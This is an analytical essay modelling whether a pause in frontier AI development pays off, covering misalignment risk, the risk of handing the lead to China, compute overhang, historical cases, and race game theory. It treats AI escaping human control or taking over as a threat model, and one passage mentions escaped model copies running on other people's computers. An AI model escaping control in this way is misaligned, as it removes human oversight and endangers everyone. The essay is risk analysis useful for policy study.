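Amodei fears that a Chinese lead in AI could end in AI escaping human control or in Chinese military domination. These can't both happen, because AI that has escaped human control won't obey the Chinese army. Amodei expects military domination only if China avoids the alignment risks, so he mostly avoids the contradiction that Bauschard sees in warning that AI could escape and then assuming that China's would stay obedient. But that condition means the harm from domination has to be multiplied by the chance that China's AI stays under control.

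Suppose the leader and the rival have the same misalignment risk, $m$, and the rival's success is worth $v$. A handover then costs

$$(1-m)(1-v)$$

With $v$ at 0.5, this is 0.40 if the risk is 20 percent, but only 0.05 if it is 90 percent. At 90 percent, humans lose control nine times out of ten whoever wins, so the winner's identity matters only one time in ten.

High misalignment risk therefore favours a pause, because there is more risk to remove and less to lose if the rival wins. Suppose a pause removes a quarter of the leader's risk, compute overhang adds 2 percentage points, and the rival's risk is the same as the leader's at full speed. If that full-speed risk is 20 percent, the pause is worth making only if the chance of handing the lead to the rival is below 7 percent. If the risk is 80 percent, the threshold rises to 64 percent. If alignment is so hard that the pause removes only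 a twentieth of the 80 percent risk, the threshold is still 17 percent. If it removes less than a fortieth, the overhang adds more risk than the pause removes, and the pause is not worth making even with no chance of a handover.

Carlsmith suggests two reasons why people worried about AI safety often ignore the danger of an authoritarian victory. Some doubt that anyone could control superintelligence, so they don't think it matters who wins. Others think permanent authoritarian rule would be far less bad than extinction, which puts $v$ well above zero. He doubts that either reason is strong enough to dismiss the danger.

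Some people may instead think that a permanent worldwide tyranny would be worse than extinction, which makes $v$ negative. At $v = -0.5$, the base case's break-even probability falls to 2.5 percent. Sharing safety research with a rival would then do harm, because it would make the tyranny more likely to succeed. If $v$ is above zero, sharing that research makes a handover less harmful, because it helps the rival keep control of its AI.

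Progress on alignment also makes leadership more valuable. If the paused leader had eliminated its misalignment risk and the rival had not, the loss from a handover would be 0.65, compared with 0.48 in the base case. Governments may therefore compete hardest when they become confident that they can control what they build.

Rival countries may still do better by slowing down together. In Carlsmith's example, a country has a 50 percent chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and its competitor has a 60 percent chance if it does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones each would create alone. Suppose the country values its own success at 1, its competitor's at 0.5, and the shared order halfway between them. Going slowly together is then worth $0.9 \times 0.75$, or about 0.68, while winning by rushing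 is worth 0.5 and letting the competitor win is worth 0.2. The country should rush if its competitor certainly will. If the competitor holds back, rushing is better only for a country that values the competitor's success at less than a ninth of its own.

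## Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump in capability

A pause that every leading developer observes gives nobody the lead, but it could still end badly if developers then used the chips and methods accumulated during the pause for training runs far larger than any before. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A developer that returned to this trend immediately after a one-year pause would start with a run five times as large as its last one. After two years, the run would be 25 times as large.

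According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang leads to a burst of progress only if labs can recover most of the progress they missed and either the restriction ends suddenly or labs get around it.

### A jump or a lasting delay

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what follows a pause. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and a developer that restarts jumps up to it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays all later progress by a year. Belrose's warning about sudden progress depends on something like the first model, while the fear that a pause would lose the American lead depends on something like the second.

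The truth is probably in between, and AI Impacts does not know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been. If it would have been almost as good, a paused developer could catch up by buying chips. If it would have been much worse, the developer would also need the methods and experience that come from years of work.

Let $f$ be the share of the missed progress that a developer recovers as soon as it restarts. After a pause of $\tau$ months,

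$$\text{jump} = f\tau, \qquad \text{lasting delay} = (1-f)\,\tau$$

where the jump is measured in months of ordinary progress. The two always add up to the length of the pause. If $f$ is one half, a twelve-month pause ends with a jump of six months' progress and leaves the developer six months behind its old schedule. Someone who says that the pause would cost the developer a full year of its lead and also store up a full year's jump has counted the same twelve months twice.

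The same calculation limits the benefit of pausing. If a developer recovers all the lost progress as soon as the pause ends, decisive AI arrives when it would have anyway, unless the pause is still in force on that date. Safety researchers then gain no time overall, because they spend an extra year with the old models instead of the stronger ones that would have come in between. They could still gain if labs moved staff and compute to safety during the pause.

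In the base case, the break-even handover probability rises from 6 to 10 percent if the 2 points of overhang risk disappear, and falls to about 2 percent if they double. But the chance of a handover also changes, because the leader loses the most time to its rival when there is no overhang and little when the overhang is large.

A large overhang does not fully protect the lead, because a rival could overtake the leader during the pause and use its advantage before the leader restarts. In a coordinated pause, the sudden jump in capability matters more than the lead.

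### What happened after other pauses

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhang in other technologies. He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 21 case studies of technological progress and the other with 135 series, mostly on costs and production. To count as overhang, a graph had to show a clear trend, then a halt, then unusually fast growth back to the trend. The halt had to have an outside cause, such as a law or a war, and the fast growth had to come from an input that had kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

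His short answer was no, and the closest case he found was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little until 1963. The war had diverted industry to other work but had also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend, and another pause followed.

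Optical cables come closer to the pattern of a stall followed by a jump, but their progress stalled because of technical difficulty rather than a pause. The next generation needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth, as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Prohibition should have been a good test, because it stopped legal brewing in the United States from 1920 to 1933 while industry improved and other countries went on brewing. Heninger found no usable cost data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

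He suggested three reasons why overhang is rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, they replaced it with strict guidelines.
- A ban drives away investors and talented people, and the people take longer to come back.
- If the banned technology is a major customer for its main input, the input improves more slowly too. Racing cars hardly affect the market for jet engines, but AI is one of the main uses of advanced chips.

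A reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a counterexample. The treaties nearly stopped battleship construction, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaties lapsed and war came, the tonnage of the US Navy rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger checked figures for several countries and found something like an overhang for the American navy, perhaps for the Italian one, and for no other great power. An expert on naval history then persuaded him that the data were unreliable, because they mixed warships with supply ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

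The expert also pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. The sixfold growth therefore reflects wartime effort more than progress stored up in peacetime. But an AI pause might also end because of a war or a sudden fear of a rival, and governments would then spend far more than before. Progress could then surge even if the pause itself had stored up little.

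Heninger's negative result is weaker evidence than one would expect from several hundred graphs. Very few of the technologies they covered had stopped for an outside reason and then been free to restart, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. He still considered an overhang plausible for AI, but thought progress would more likely resume at its old rate or more slowly.

### Whether bottlenecks would slow the restart

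Another essay from 2023 argued that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI progress needs. Companies would invest less in chip design, factories, data centres and research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these steps have to happen in order, so developers could not catch up on all of them at once by spending more. The essay cited that year's chip shortage as evidence, because manufacturers had failed to keep up even during a boom.

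It also argued that an overhang does serious harm only if developers use it up very quickly. Suppose the dangerous stage of AI development would last two years without a pause. If developers take about two years after a pause to use the accumulated chips and methods, researchers lose little of their time with the strongest models. They lose a lot only if developers use them within months.

Several readers replied that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, while most research and the demand for chips to run existing models would continue. The chip shortage could also be due to Nvidia facing too little competition or to the time it takes to build factories, and neither would stop chips from piling up over several years.

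One of them estimated the effect of a three-year pause. If chips improved fourfold each year, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute at the end. Better methods would contribute at least another factor of 64, and budgets that doubled each year a factor of eight, for a total of about 32,000. This estimate is much too high. At Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent improvement a year, chips would improve only 3.3-fold. For methods, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that each unit of training compute goes about 3.5 times as far each year, or 43 times as far after three years. With the same eightfold growth in budgets, the total is about 1,100. At recent rates, three years without a pause would bring a factor of about 5,400, so even this pause would leave a lasting delay.

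### What the pause leaves running

The table shows the same calculation for a one-year pause, with different things continuing during it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. At recent rates it grows 17.5-fold in a year, fivefold from larger runs and 3.5-fold from methods. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 to the fivefold growth, and the rest comes from the extra money, chips and time that developers put into their largest runs (labelled "growing budgets" in the table). The calculation assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always brings the same amount of progress.

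| What continues during the pause | Effective compute of the first run, relative to the last | Jump in months of progress | Lasting delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, better chips and growing budgets | 17.5 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Research and better chips | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Better chips and growing budgets | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Better chips only | 1.5 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 12.0 |

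A pause only on large training runs could therefore end in a jump of almost the whole year's progress. If developers also stop research into better methods and do not increase their budgets, improvements in chips would add less than two months of progress. A treaty that also froze chip production and design would prevent a jump, but the pause would delay progress by its full length.

The first row is an upper limit. AI Impacts points out that a training run of $10^{28}$ operations would go better for a lab that had done one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier, and that some new methods work only at larger scale. A paused lab would also lose some of the revenue, investors, skilled staff, useful data and research speed that stronger models bring, all of which help labs make further progress.

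AI Impacts doubts that a limit on training would push labs to find better methods faster, because labs were presumably already looking for them as fast as they could, and staff who run large training projects cannot easily switch to inventing new algorithms. It also notes that some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas, create no overhang of this kind.

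### Using the extra chips for speed or for safety

A developer does not have to use all the compute it has gained to speed up progress. In Gan's learn-then-replay policy, a lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it repeats its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The lab can use the rest to do safety research or serve customers.

If the lab goes back to spending half, it has four times the original compute for capability research, which doubles the speed of research in Gan's model. The next table shows how much time the lab would recover. Research speed at a given capability level grows at a rate $\gamma$, which is half the growth rate of compute, and the amount of research between the start and end of the takeoff is fixed. If a pause lasts from month 0 to month 12 and the takeoff would otherwise take 18 months, the new end date $T$ satisfies

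$$\int_{12}^{T} e^{\gamma t}\,dt = \int_{0}^{18} e^{\gamma t}\,dt$$

| Growth of the lab's compute in a year | Share needed to repeat the original path | Length of the takeoff at the usual share, in months | Lasting delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.5% | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 2.6-fold | 19% | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| 1.5-fold | 34% | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| None | 50% | 18.0 | 12.0 |

With fourfold growth, the lab recovers nearly seven of the twelve months through a faster takeoff overall rather than a single jump. Researchers therefore have 11 months instead of 18 to study the models that appear during the takeoff.

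That speed increases the risk. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause devoted to safety leaves a 15 percent risk if the lab then keeps to its original pace, and about 20 percent if it returns to full research spending. With a starting risk of 20 percent and only ordinary safety work during the pause, the same formulas give 8 percent at the original pace and 11 percent at the faster one. That 3-point difference is close to the 2 points that the base case assumes for overhang. At the faster pace, the lab finishes almost seven months earlier. A leader whose rival had kept working might feel forced to accept the extra risk. Countries that had paused together could agree to restart slowly, though Gan warns that growing compute would also help a country that cheated.

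### How fast compute is growing

Gan's fourfold growth is faster than the growth of the world's AI compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The installed stock also includes chips from earlier years, so it grows even when sales are flat. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then stayed flat from the first day of a pause, the stock would still almost double in the following year, ignoring chips that wear out. Weaker demand would therefore do little to prevent an overhang in a short pause.

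Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, which corresponds to the second row of the table. These estimates count chips that manufacturers have sold, some of which may not be running yet.

The leading labs have grown faster than the total. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power itself grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Gan's assumption is thus reasonable for a leading lab in normal times. It is less certain to hold during a pause, because a lab can outgrow the rest of the industry only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. That requires revenue and investors, and both might be harder to find if the lab could not release better models. Much of the world's AI compute belongs to companies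 other than the top labs, so most of the new chips would probably still sell.

A pause could also create an overhang without larger training runs, because the chips that accumulate could run many more copies of the next dangerous model, including copies that had escaped to other people's computers. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* noted that GPT-4 probably needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that continued, a model that arrived a year late could run almost five times as many copies as on its original date. This would be true even if progress resumed at its old rate, so it is an exception to the rule that a full delay leaves no overhang.

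### Whether better methods need more compute

How much a pause on training runs or chips achieves depends on what drives progress in methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it comes from experiments, and that compute is what limits the number of experiments. If $A$ is the quality of the methods and $E$ the compute available for experiments, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

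where $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find and $\lambda$ how much extra compute helps. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the equation, this implies that they rise and fall in proportion, so halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizons.

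Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. In both families, time horizons rose with training compute at about the same rate. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. They do not consider two families decisive, and the test did not cover whether the development of new methods is limited by experiments.

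If compute growth slows as OpenAI's spending projections suggest, then in the model, the first AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes such tasks 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it otherwise would. Slowing compute growth would therefore be a powerful way to pace AI development, and it would not leave unused chips behind.

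Applied to a pause, the equation can produce either of the two models that AI Impacts describes. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and research stops for a year while compute keeps growing fourfold a year. When research restarts, the total research behind the methods is 75 percent below its old trend. Because experiments now have four times as much compute, the shortfall halves every six months, and the methods return to the trend within a few years. If compute also stops growing during the pause, progress resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind.

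The assumption that compute limits new methods rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this could happen. It starts from a standard economic formula in which the speed of AI research depends on compute $K$ and cognitive labour $L$:

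$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is negative, no amount of extra labour can push the speed of research above $2^{-1/\rho}K$. Estimates from other industries put $\rho$ between $-1.2$ and $-0.15$, which would limit research to between 2 and about 100 times its present speed. Forethought thinks the value for AI is probably between $-0.2$ and 0, which would put the limit at 32 times the present speed or higher. One reason is that with better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more of them. Another is that the estimates from other industries measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

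Methods have kept improving over the past ten years, even though the number of experiments close in size to the largest models that the world's chips can support has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the chip supply. This weakens the possible objection that only experiments of that size count. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

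That would be far larger than the 17.5-fold jump after a one-year pause. If software progress can run away like this, a ban on large training runs that lets research continue might not slow AI at all, and the stored chips would be a small part of the problem. They would still matter somewhat, because the limit in the formula rises in proportion to compute. A runaway that began after a pause, with 2.6 times as many chips, could reach 2.6 times the top speed.

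Both papers date from 2025, before the acceleration that Amodei attributes mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. If he is right, labour now limits progress more than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and a pause that allows AI research to continue would slow progress less than it would have in 2025.

### How the pause ends

An overhang causes no jump in capability while the restriction holds. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training could disappear suddenly. It might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because attitudes had changed or a rival had made a frightening advance. Labs might also move abroad or train in secret. The danger is greatest if the pause ends when models are already close to dangerous, because that is when researchers and regulators most need time with each new model.

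For this reason, AI Impacts advises governments to decide in advance what will replace a limit when it ends. They could require safety tests for each large training run, or raise the limit gradually. If the limit rose fivefold each year after a one-year pause, training runs would grow at their old rate without a sudden jump in size. But developers would never recover the lost year, and a country could accept that delay only if its rivals kept to the same limit.

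## Which combinations of estimates make a pause harmful

A pause does harm either because compute overhang and waiting add more danger than safety research removes, or because the handover probability is above its break-even value. The table varies the base case from the first section, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Estimates changed | Gain if the leader keeps its lead, in points | Loss if the rival finishes first, in points | Break-even handover probability |
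|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| Misalignment risk of 5% | −0.75 | 59 | none |
| Misalignment risk of 60%, and 70% for the rival | 13 | 38 | 34% |
| Rival's success worth nothing | 3 | 83 | 4% |
| Rival's success worth 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Pause removes half the risk | 8 | 53 | 15% |
| Pause removes half the risk and rival's success worth 0.9 | 8 | 25 | 32% |
| Waiting costs 1 point | 2 | 48 | 4% |

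If misalignment risk is 5 percent, the pause removes 1.25 percentage points of risk and overhang adds 2, so the pause is harmful even if no lead is lost. To help at all, it would have to remove more than 40 percent of the misalignment risk. That threshold falls to 10 percent if the risk is 20 percent, and to about 3 percent if the risk is 60 percent.

Keeping overhang at 2 points may bias the comparison against a pause when AI is fairly safe, because a faster takeoff should then be less dangerous too. If overhang always added a tenth of the original risk, it would add only half a point when that risk is 5 percent. The gain from a pause would then be 0.75 points, and the break-even handover probability would be about 1 percent.

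Even the direction of the overhang effect is uncertain. In Gan's takeoff model, a lab that pauses restarts with more compute, so it spends less time operating each of the later, more dangerous models. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would still lower the risk if it began before month 12.8 of the 18-month takeoff, and raise it if it began later. This result assumes that the danger of training stronger models rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If the danger rises faster, rapid catch-up after the pause could make even an early pause harmful.

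### Which estimate matters where

The next table varies the misalignment risk and the share of it that a pause removes. The rival's risk is always 10 points higher than the leader's, overhang adds 2 points, and the rival's success is worth 0.5. "None" means the pause adds risk even if the leader keeps its lead.

| Misalignment risk at full speed | Pause removes 10% of it | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
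| 5% | none | none | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | none | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 6% | 15% | 22% |
| 40% | 5% | 19% | 34% | 44% |
| 60% | 14% | 34% | 53% | 63% |
| 75% | 24% | 49% | 67% | 76% |

The survey medians of 5 to 10 percent fall in the top two rows, where a unilateral pause is hard to justify, but the risk at full speed is probably higher. The lower case in Gan's model is 25 percent. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave that figure in 2022 as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. If a pause removed a quarter of that risk, the break-even value would be 9 percent.

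When misalignment risk is low, the most important question is whether safety research removes more danger than compute overhang adds. A pause that makes AI less safe is harmful whatever one thinks of China. At around 20 percent risk, the value placed on the rival's success matters about as much as the productivity of safety research. Raising that value from 0 to 0.9 moves the break-even probability from 4 to 15 percent. At 60 percent risk, the productivity of safety research matters more. The same change in the value of the rival's success only doubles the break-even probability, from 25 to 50 percent, because the rival would probably lose control of its AI anyway.

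Someone who is unsure about these estimates cannot simply use their averages. Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly safe or very dangerous. In the first case, the risk is 5 percent and a pause removes three quarters of it. In the second, the risk is 60 percent and a pause removes a tenth of it. The average risk is 32.5 percent and the average share removed is 42.5 percent, which gives a break-even probability of 23 percent. But calculating the gains and losses separately for each case and then averaging them gives only 7 percent. Using the averages makes a pause look better than it is because it ignores that a pause removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is higher.

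### If the rival might win anyway

The base case assumes that a leader who continues is certain to finish first. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of winning even without a pause, a fifth of the pause's benefit disappears, and the break-even probability falls from 6 to 5 percent. In an even race it falls to 3 percent.

A close race also makes it easier to lose the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that a state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. With the base-case figures, a unilateral pause is then worthwhile only if the leader would otherwise have at least a 98 percent chance of winning. That threshold falls to 95 percent if the pause removes half the risk, and to 85 percent if the risk is 60 percent for the leader and 70 percent for the rival. A short pause would probably shift the odds by less than a factor of 4.5.

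Lawfare instead argues that if China had caught up, the United States should race less and collaborate more. The calculation supports this for a pause by both countries. In an even race, a joint pause that removes a quarter of each country's risk gains 2.9 points, almost as much as in the base case, because it also makes a Chinese victory safer. The case for a unilateral pause weakens as the US lead shrinks, and in an even race such a pause gains at most 1.5 points.

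### If the leader can restart early

A leader does not have to finish a pause that is going badly. With a handover probability of 10 percent, the base-case pause is worth 0.782, compared with 0.80 for continuing. Suppose the leader notices the rival's progress in eight out of ten of the dangerous cases, restarts halfway through the pause, and still finishes first. In those cases the pause achieves half of its safety gain and creates half of the overhang. The expected value is then

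$$0.90\times 0.83+0.08\times 0.815+0.02\times 0.35\approx 0.819$$

The pause is now useful instead of harmful, because the chance of a handover that the leader fails to prevent has fallen to only 2 percent. The value of a flexible pause therefore depends on how likely the leader is to notice a coming handover too late. Companies' undisclosed internal models make this more likely, and a government under pressure from campaigners might also be slow to restart development.

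The option to restart is worth less if the leader nearly always has to use it. A pause that always ended halfway would gain only 1.5 points, half the planned gain.

### Two public models with opposite answers

Two rough models published online give opposite answers on whether the US should race China to build transformative AI. The first, a simulation run many thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from ranges, slightly favours racing. The second, which its author built in less than an hour using Squiggle, a program for calculating with ranges, estimates that racing destroys about half of the future's expected value.

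| Input | Simulation | Squiggle model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the US finishes first if it races | 53% | 75% |
| Chance that the US finishes first if it does not race | 0% | 70% |
| Chance of keeping control of AI if the US races | 90% for the US, 80% for China | 25% |
| Chance of keeping control of AI if the US does not race | 85% for China | 50% |

This report takes the Squiggle inputs from a critic's summary, and the 53 percent follows from the simulation's results. The simulation also scores outcomes from 0 for extinction to 1 for a safe success by an international consortium working without time pressure. A safe American success after a race scores 0.95, and a safe Chinese success scores 0.80 after a race and 0.85 without one. On average, racing scores 0.754 and not racing 0.722, the opposite of what the author had expected.

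The models differ most in how much restraint reduces America's chance of winning. In the simulation, America always loses if it does not race, while in the Squiggle model not racing lowers its chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. The models also differ in how much a race adds to the risk of losing control. In the simulation, if China builds AI, an American race raises that risk by 5 points, from 15 to 20 percent. In the Squiggle model, a race raises it by 25 points.

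Each model's answer changes if it uses the other's figures for danger or leadership. With the Squiggle model's chances of keeping control, the simulation would favour not racing, valued at 0.43, over racing, valued at 0.22. The Squiggle model would favour racing only if restraint reduced the US lead by much more than estimated. If China's success is worth nothing, that would require a US chance of winning without a race below 37.5 percent.

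The simulation's result is also sensitive to smaller changes. The simulation's critic, who had built the Squiggle model, thought AI developed by China without a race would probably be safer than AI developed by the US in one. Lowering the estimated risk of AI developed by China without a race from 15 to 11 percent would make the two choices equal.

### What critics found missing

A reader of the simulation objected that it drew the American and Chinese dates for transformative AI independently. The dates are spread over decades, mostly because nobody knows how hard the technology is to build, but that difficulty is the same for both countries. When the dates are drawn separately, China's average lag of one year is tiny compared with the random differences between them, so the US wins only 53 percent of the simulated races.

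The reader suggested placing China one year behind the US, with a standard deviation of one year. The author made the Chinese date depend on the American one and reported no perceptible change in results. But with the reader's figures, the US should win 84 percent of races, which raises the value of racing to about 0.82. The mistake had made racing look worse than the model's own assumptions imply.

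Other critics rejected the assumption that China is certain to win if the US does not race, because the US could slow down and still be ahead, or its restraint could lead China to slow down too. With that assumption, the simulation models giving up the race, which few supporters of a pause want. Many would resume if China refused to cooperate. A slower US that kept its 10 percent risk would need a 24 percent chance of finishing first for restraint to do as well as racing in the original simulation, and a 74 percent chance with the corrected dates.

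The most basic objection was that the simulation leaves out game theory, because its inputs do not let either country respond to what the other does. If both countries think slower AI would be better for the world, each one's decision depends on whether it expects the other to reciprocate. Critics disagreed about how much reciprocity would help. Standard theory predicts no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, because each side expects betrayal in the last round and so has no reason to cooperate in the one before. Cooperation can survive if another round is always likely enough, or if each side believes the other will copy what it does.

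One reader pointed out that a promise never to race could make an agreement less likely, since China would no longer need one to stop the US from racing. The US could instead keep racing while campaigning for a joint project. In the simulation, the US can only do one or the other, and campaigning is better only if its chance of success is above about 12 percent, or 38 percent with the corrected dates. If the US can do both at once, campaigning is worthwhile at lower odds.

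### Why developers might race at a loss

The calculations above ask what is best overall, but competitors choose what is best for themselves. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the fear of catastrophe may have no effect on that choice. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the first AGI stays under control, $Z$ the prize for building it, $I$ the cost of doing so, and $D$ the harm to everyone if it escapes. If the winner takes everything, the two sides receive

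$$\text{leader}=\pi Z-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{follower}=-(1-\pi)D$$

The leader and the follower bear the same expected harm, so it cancels out of the comparison, and leading is better whenever the expected prize exceeds the cost ($\pi Z>I$). For example, with an 80 percent chance of control, a prize of 1, a cost of 0.1 and a harm of 5, the leader expects to lose 0.3 and the follower 1.0. A rational player would therefore build AGI that it expects to do more harm than good. Tan calls this range of conditions the suicide region.

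A player that thinks its rival is less careful has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's chance of keeping control were only 70 percent, following would mean an expected loss of 1.5. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium, and it grows with the harm the player expects from a catastrophe. So the people most afraid of AI may race hardest if they also distrust their competitors.

The harm cancels out only because the rival builds AGI just as soon, and just as carelessly, whether or not the other player waits. Tan's game describes a race already under way, in which waiting brings no safety benefit. But a leader several months ahead can lower its own risk and still finish first, so Tan's result is more relevant to close competitors, for whom stopping mostly determines who builds the dangerous system.

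*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race even when they expect AGI to be harmful. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the industry's resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival even if it left the market, so it may as well try to win.

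Unlike Tan's rival, competitors in this model slow down when one firm credibly commits to developing AGI more slowly and safely, and this can leave all the firms better off. The base case leaves this reaction out. Suppose the rival's chance of winning was 30 percent before the pause. The break-even handover probability would be 4 percent if the rival ignored the pause, but would return to 6 percent if the pause led the rival to cut its misalignment risk from 30 to 25 percent. This works only if competitors believe the commitment, and they may not be convinced by a pause that the leader plans to abandon as soon as they get close.

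The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also gives a reason to be careful about slowing AI by restricting compute. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. In that case, restricting compute could make firms less careful. Merging firms can help in some circumstances, as can starting a cautious public project, which could encourage private competitors to take more care.

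Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize with the loser of the race. In the example above, a player would race for any prize above 0.125. If the loser received 40 percent of the prize, the player would race only for a prize above 0.625, and if the two shared it equally, neither would gain by being first. Sharing the prize also makes the rival's success worth more to the leader. If that value rises to 0.9 in the base case, the break-even handover probability rises to 15 percent, so a believable promise to share AI's benefits would make a unilateral pause less dangerous.

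### When stopping together works and stopping alone does not

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, calculates how high misalignment risk must be before two countries can keep a joint pause without punishing cheats. If neither builds superintelligence, both receive nothing. If one builds it, it either wins or causes a catastrophe for both. When the catastrophe is $d$ times as bad as winning is good, neither wants to break the pause if the misalignment risk is above

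$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

The probability of catastrophe above which a coordinated pause is stable is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if it is equally bad. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country can't lose to a rival that has paused. But if the rival is certain to build, each country still does better by building too. A unilateral pause can therefore be a mistake under the same estimates that make a coordinated pause stable.

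A reader objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe, because the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. The threshold would then be 50 percent or higher. The essay also compares racing with never building superintelligence, but a temporary pause preserves the chance of a good outcome later, which makes breaking the pause less tempting.

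The agreement game in Gan's work on verification assumes the opposite, that each country would gain by cheating if nobody noticed. Whether it would gain also depends on the level of risk. In his main example, a country that advances alone faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If that chance were above 34 percent and his other figures stayed the same, advancing secretly would no longer be more attractive than cooperating. Inspectors would then be needed mainly to reassure each side that the other understands the danger.

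When misalignment risk is lower, whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the rival is to cheat. With the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable in Gan's example, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. If the rival took the lead every time it cheated successfully, the base-case pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of the rival cheating were below 9 percent. If misalignment risk were 60 percent for the leader and 70 percent for the rival, the pause would be worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of cheating. If the rival were certain to cheat, limiting its chance of success to 6 percent would take about four times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example.

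### Where the three positions fall

The next table gives figures that fit the arguments of each of the three main positions, and divides opponents of a pause into three groups. Few of the people involved have published numbers, and none has endorsed a full set, so the figures are only illustrations. The table assumes that the rival's risk is 10 points higher than the leader's. The last column also assumes that both sides comply and that enforcement does no harm.

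| Position | Misalignment risk | Share that a short pause removes | Added by overhang | Value of rival's success | Break-even handover probability if the leader stops alone | Gain if both sides stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause even if the lead is at risk | 75% | 10% | 2 points | 0.5 | 24% | 5.5 points |
| Slow down as far as the lead allows | 20% | 50% | 2 points | 0.25 | 11% | 8 points |
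| Keep the lead, because China must not win | 20% | 25% | 2 points | 0 | 4% | 3 points |
| Keep going, because AI is fairly safe | 5% | 25% | 2 points | 0.5 | none | −0.75 points |
| Keep going, because a pause makes AI more dangerous | 10% | 10% | 5 points | 0.5 | none | −4 points |

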